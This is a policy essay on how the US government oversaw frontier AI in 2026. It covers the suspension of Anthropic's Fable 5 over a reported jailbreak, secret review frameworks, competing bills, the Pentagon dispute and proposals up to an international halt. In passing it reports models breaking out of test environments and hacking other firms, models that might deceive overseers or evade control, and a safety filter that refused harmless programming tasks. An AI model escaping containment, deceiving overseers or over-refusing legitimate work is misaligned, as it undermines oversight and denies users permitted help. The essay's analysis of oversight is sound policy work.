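Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. The more restricted Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

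On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user.

Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had shown the government a jailbreak in which the user asks Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It reviewed a demonstration and found only minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

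The government had a different complaint. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had responded recklessly to problems with Fable and had been unwilling to address them (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). This concern is reasonable in principle, since Anthropic itself had warned officials in April about what a Mythos-class model could do, and a flaw in Fable's safeguards might have given anyone that ability.

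But the public evidence for such a drastic step is weak. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, said that almost nobody in his industry believed the step had a factual basis. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of the export control bureau later told Congress that no interagency review took place and that the law did not require one. Commerce therefore acted without a formal check by agencies such as the NSA, which has far more expertise in hacking.

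On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved, about 20 at first. Hours later, Anthropic said it could restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune reported that the government's letter changed nothing for Fable 5.

So the version with fewer safeguards came back before the safer one. This order makes sense if the government's main concern was who could use the models, but seems backwards if it was judging the models themselves.

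OpenAI said government control of access should not "become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and businesses. It also said Sol did not cross OpenAI's risk threshold, though it admitted that unforeseen risks were possible. The objection is strongest on defence, since organisations left out of the preview could not use the model to find and fix their own vulnerabilities. The delay was short. The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

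The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to DW, the Commerce Secretary wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively. Anthropic had also trained a new filter to block the reported jailbreak, but The Decoder notes that the filter rejected harmless programming tasks more often.

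Anthropic said that CAISI had tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. An agency's assessment is less credible when the tested company reports it than when the agency publishes it.

The episode shows why a developer needs an agreement about bad test results. Both governments had tested Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic had said openly that narrow jailbreaks were likely, but there was no public standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would order a withdrawal.

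### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework by 3 August and discussed it with companies the next day. An official confirmed this to CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) but didn't describe the contents. According to the AI Now Institute, only participating companies can read the framework.

Press leaks have revealed some details of the framework. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that it covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability and exempts American open-weight models, which anyone can download. Ramkumar's sources expected disagreements over what "state-of-the-art" means. The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

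In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare on 13 October, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who has access to the framework and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The administration had not published the framework's text by then, and it does not appear to have done so since.

A company that works with UK AISI needs to know whether the framework lets it share unreleased models with foreign governments. OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6.2 Astra to test in November, before the model's launch, which suggests that the framework does not block such sharing entirely. But OpenAI may have needed permission, and the June directive, as Anthropic described it, would have covered British testers too. A developer should get a written answer from the US government before it promises access to anyone abroad.

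The government can reasonably keep the benchmarks secret, because a published hacking test could help attackers, and developers could train models to pass it. These reasons don't apply to the rules on who decides, how long a review can last and how a company can appeal. Unless those rules are public, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats competitors equally. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, points out that officials could secretly give one political party early access and refuse the other.

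### What the American process misses

The order defines covered models only by their cyber capabilities. These matter for extreme AI risk because a model that can break into secure networks could more easily escape its developer's control. But Zero Energy tested whether models could attack a network when asked, and an official worried about a takeover also needs to know whether they would do so unasked. A model could also stay below the NSA's threshold while being very good at deceiving its overseers, speeding up AI research or helping to design a biological weapon. The order does not prevent a developer from offering agencies tests for these dangers, and the developer should offer them without waiting for a request.

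Another weakness is that the order allows the review to happen after thousands of employees and AI agents have used the model for months. A developer could involve the government earlier by asking the NSA about a model under development, but the order does not require this. After the summer's hacking incidents, a panellist from LawAI, a legal research group, argued that voluntary reports were insufficient and that governments needed to see more of how developers use models internally.

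OpenAI says it runs an alignment evaluation before staff may use a new model, and that this evaluation can block internal use. A developer with such a process could let an agency test the model at this earlier stage and see the company's own results. This would add little delay, since the developer already has to pause for its own tests.

Voluntary testing has started to work like approval. The Center for American Progress calls the process voluntary in name only, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion by 26 June. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports a White House official's denial that the government approves releases, but it also describes officials deciding which organisations get the newest models. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping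 the review would be risky, especially if safety concerns came up later, and the events of June support that view.

Compulsory approval is not necessarily worse than voluntary testing. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and transparent process. Some bills before Congress would require approval. Informal compulsory approval is a particular problem for safety, because a developer has a reason to show officials less if they can turn any finding into a ban without published criteria. A company can reduce that temptation by committing in advance to give testers the same access whatever they find, and by asking the agency for written reasons whenever it wants a release delayed.

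## How much government involvement in development to ask for

Proposals for government involvement in AI development range from almost none to an international halt. Each would require the developer to give up something different.

| Proposal | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|
| Self-policing | Some money, and some privacy towards its own auditors |
| Government help with security | Secrecy about its defences, and probably some freedom over hiring and working practices |
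| Evaluators inside the company, or approval before release | The final say over when to release a model, and perhaps when staff can use it |
| A single national project | Its independence |
| An international slowdown or halt | Progress at the frontier for as long as the agreement lasts |

### Self-policing

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of about a page. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

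1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

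The reports stop at the board. No layer sends anything to a government agency, even though the White House arranged the agreement.

The best argument for the Accord is that companies could start at once. Their own staff also know the systems better than any official does, and the controls apply during training, long before the government's voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 has to begin.

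But nothing happens to a company that ignores the Accord. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, objects that companies are writing their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other firms. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed such incidents before they signed the Accord.

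Supporters can reply that voluntary rules may become binding over time. The Accord mentions possible future laws, and Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. That puts more pressure on developers than the Accord does, though an auditor still has a reason not to upset the company that pays it. A developer could fix the largest gap without anyone's permission by sending the auditor's full report to a government agency on the same day the board receives it.

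### Government help with security

Clymer wants intelligence agencies to help with security early. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, sets out five levels of protection. The highest is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The report concluded that no company could reach that level at the time, and that companies would need help from the national security community to get there.

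Security also matters for any plan to slow down. A developer six months ahead of its rivals could spend some of those months on safety work. If a foreign intelligence service copies its weights, the developer immediately loses that lead, and the thief may take fewer precautions.

Asking a security agency for help is risky because agencies that can stop break-ins also know how to carry them out. An agency that has mapped a company's defences could later use what it learned against the company, or press for favours in return for its help. In the United States, the most suitable agency is the NSA, which is part of the department that Anthropic has been fighting in court.

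A developer could reduce this danger by having the agency attack its defences and report the weaknesses without keeping a copy of the weights, under an agreement separate from any sale of AI services. Some risk would remain, but a company that refuses all help still faces foreign intelligence services, which won't agree to any limits. Help with security is the easiest form of government involvement to justify, because protecting the weights is useful whether or not one accepts Clymer's forecasts.

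### Evaluators inside companies and approval before release

By 4 December 2026, there were three serious proposals in Congress for regulating frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in who does the testing and how much the government controls.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who evaluates models | Main powers and limits |
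|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government staff based inside the companies | Binding safety standards; the Commerce Secretary can block a release; developers are liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent verification organisations | A licensing system, with approval required before release |
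| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act fits extreme risk best. Its evaluators would test models before internal deployment as well as before release, so they would see a model before it helped build its successor. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A developer that wants to slow down but fears being overtaken should welcome this power, because it could apply to every American competitor at once.

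The bill's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would start after 18 months. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months holds, the length of task that AI models can complete would grow 32-fold in that period. A developer lobbying on this bill should probably focus mostly on getting the evaluators in sooner. It could also invite them in before the law requires it.

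The usual objection to giving the government power to block models is that it isn't competent to make these decisions. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models support this objection, since the Commerce Department imposed them without a formal review by other agencies. Officials with a permanent power to block models could make the same mistake more often, or use the power against companies they dislike.

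But the government made that mistake under the current informal system. A statute could require published standards, written reasons and a right of appeal, none of which protected Anthropic in June. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process and describe the emergency power as targeted. Whether the final text provides due process and keeps the power targeted matters more to a developer than whether Congress calls the system licensing.

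None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Only the SAFE AI Act has any Republican sponsors, and it has just one. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump has resisted new safety rules and could veto a bill.

#### Anthropic's own draft

Anthropic has been circulating a different bill. Under its draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the draft would override some state AI laws and let companies pay their own evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger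 would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act as it then stood, and that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic had already told Politico that the draft contained sensible policies it had been proposing to federal and state lawmakers since June.

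A high threshold protects companies from arbitrary orders, but requiring the danger to be "imminent" is a serious problem for extreme risk. A model that speeds up research on a more dangerous successor may not threaten anyone this month, and by the time the danger is imminent, the government may be too late. The draft is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's public call for slower progress, because it gives the government much more power to stop a particular disaster than to control the pace of progress.

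### A single national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that no start-up could handle superintelligence, and he expected the US government to take charge of the effort by about 2027 or 2028. Companies would take part more like defence contractors, and the core researchers would move to a secure facility.

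Aschenbrenner gives three reasons for wanting this. Only a government can protect the weights from China. A public chain of command is safer than a chief executive who answers to almost nobody. And a project with a comfortable lead could slow down at the most dangerous moment, which companies racing each other could not do.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research non-profit, replied in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024) that although a merger would end the race between Western companies, it might push China to race harder. They are also unsure whether it would reduce theft. A single project would have fewer points of entry to guard, but it would be a more attractive target, and a government could help several companies with security without merging them.

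Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralising AI development would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. When several companies have models of similar strength, each limits what the others can do, and customers or officials can turn to another company. A merged project would give one group control of by far the most capable AI systems in the West.

Aschenbrenner answers that the American government has courts, elections and a constitution, while a private company has only a board. This is a reasonable point about companies, but it is less convincing for a secret military project, where judges and legislators may know little and tend to defer to officials on national security.

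### What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon

There is already some evidence of how the US government treats a developer that says no. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from the court's opinion:

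- In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept.
- Anthropic refused on 26 February.
- On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Anthropic received the notice by email the next day.
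- On 6 March the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days at most.

The designation still stood in late November. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it two to one, under a 2018 law on procurement security. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk.

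On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same judges or the full court. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. It also says the decision conflicts with a Northern California federal court's ruling on a parallel designation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

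In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample, and a rehearing would not mean that Anthropic wins.

The Pentagon, like any military, has good reason not to depend on a supplier that reserves the right to decide which lawful operations its software will support. But it could have bought from another supplier, and the designation had much wider effects than a lost contract would have had. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

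Even so, Anthropic survived the refusal. Amodei signed the Accord at the White House four days after losing in court, and the NSA was reportedly using Mythos Preview in the spring, after its parent department had ordered the removal of Anthropic's products. Officials seem to have made an exception for a model they badly wanted, and a developer with weaker models might not get one.

A company considering Clymer's suggestion to win military contracts should expect the limits in a contract to last only until the customer changes its terms. It should decide which uses it will refuse, and what losses it can bear, before the customer depends on its models. The dispute is also an argument against a national project. Anthropic could refuse because it was a separate company. Nobody inside a government project would have that independence, so any limits on domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons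 would have to be in law from the start.

### An international slowdown or halt

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, compare four paths: light regulation, an American national project, a stand-off in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, and an international halt. They favour the halt. To make it possible, they want governments to first build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) also proposes an international agreement.

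An agreement of this kind is the only proposal here that deals directly with the race between countries. American regulation can stop OpenAI and Anthropic from rushing to beat each other, but it can't stop them from worrying about China. A halt would also give researchers time to find out how hard alignment is, which Clymer's plan treats as unknown.

The main objection is that a government could sign the agreement and carry on in secret, leaving the countries that kept their word behind. Supporters reply that frontier training needs very large numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make, and data centres that are difficult to hide, so inspectors could count them. This works less well as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, and a monitoring system that is adequate today could miss a dangerous project in a few years. That is a good reason to start building one now,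 even for people who doubt that a halt will ever happen.

The cost to developers would be enormous. Basu notes that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described how the company could reach a valuation above $2 trillion, and investors would presumably pay much less for a company that could not build better models. Existing products could keep earning money under most versions of the idea, but developers should expect their shareholders to resist.

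Some American politicians want the United States to go further on its own. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders helped to unveil in September would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). An American ban can't by itself bind a Chinese developer, so unless other countries adopted something similar, it would take American companies out of the race while developers elsewhere continued.

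### Where the positions part

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has tried to put numbers on how much political will matters. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) he estimates the chance of an AI takeover in five situations:

| Situation | Greenblatt's estimate of takeover risk |
|---|---|
| A strong international agreement allows a long slowdown, perhaps ten years | 7% |
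| The US government makes lead time a top priority, allowing one to three years for safety | 13% |
| The leading company spends much of its lead of a few months on safety | 20% |
| The leading company is mostly unconcerned, but 10 to 30 of its staff work seriously on the danger | 45% |
| Almost nobody with influence tries to reduce the risk | 75% |

These estimates are one researcher's judgements, not the results of a formal model, but the two biggest improvements on this list need no government involvement. The estimate falls by 30 percentage points if 10 to 30 people at a mostly unconcerned leading company work seriously on the danger, and by another 25 if the company's leaders decide to use their lead for safety. A strong international agreement would then lower it by another 13. A developer that lobbies for a treaty while neglecting its own precautions therefore has the wrong priorities.

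Greenblatt's figures also cover only takeover by AI systems. Clymer's definition of extreme risk includes people using AI to overthrow democratic governments, and measures that reduce one danger may increase the other. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked on safety at OpenAI, makes the same point about failures in general. For example, moving all frontier research into a guarded government facility would make theft harder, but fewer outsiders could notice an abuse of power.

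Much of the disagreement is about government competence, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Technical bodies did well when they had time and a clear task, as with UK AISI's hacking test and the nuclear agency's work on Anthropic's filter. The worst decision was the Commerce Department's June order. This record supports giving technical agencies more power under written rules, and it is evidence against letting a Cabinet secretary run all of frontier AI.

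People on every side of this question worry about theft, but they draw different conclusions from it. Aschenbrenner thinks serious security requires a national project. If government agencies can protect three or four companies nearly as well, most of that security argument for a national project fails. Nobody has tried this at the level of security RAND describes, so a developer that accepts government help now would also provide some evidence of whether it works.

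Aschenbrenner wants America to be far enough ahead of China to slow down safely. Barnett and Scher doubt that a country in a race would stop when it should, and the behaviour of American companies so far gives their doubt some support. A great deal depends on whether Chinese leaders would accept inspections, and Washington can find that out only by making a serious offer. A developer can ask for talks and for research on verification without first settling who is right.

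Concentrated power is the hardest of these dangers to correct afterwards. Congress can withdraw evaluators or rewrite a bad licensing law, but it would be much harder to split up a national project once one organisation held the best models, the chips and most of the leading researchers. Given the uncertainty about the other three questions, a developer should ask for security help and for evaluators with real powers under published rules, support preparations for an international agreement, and oppose a merger unless the case for it becomes much stronger.
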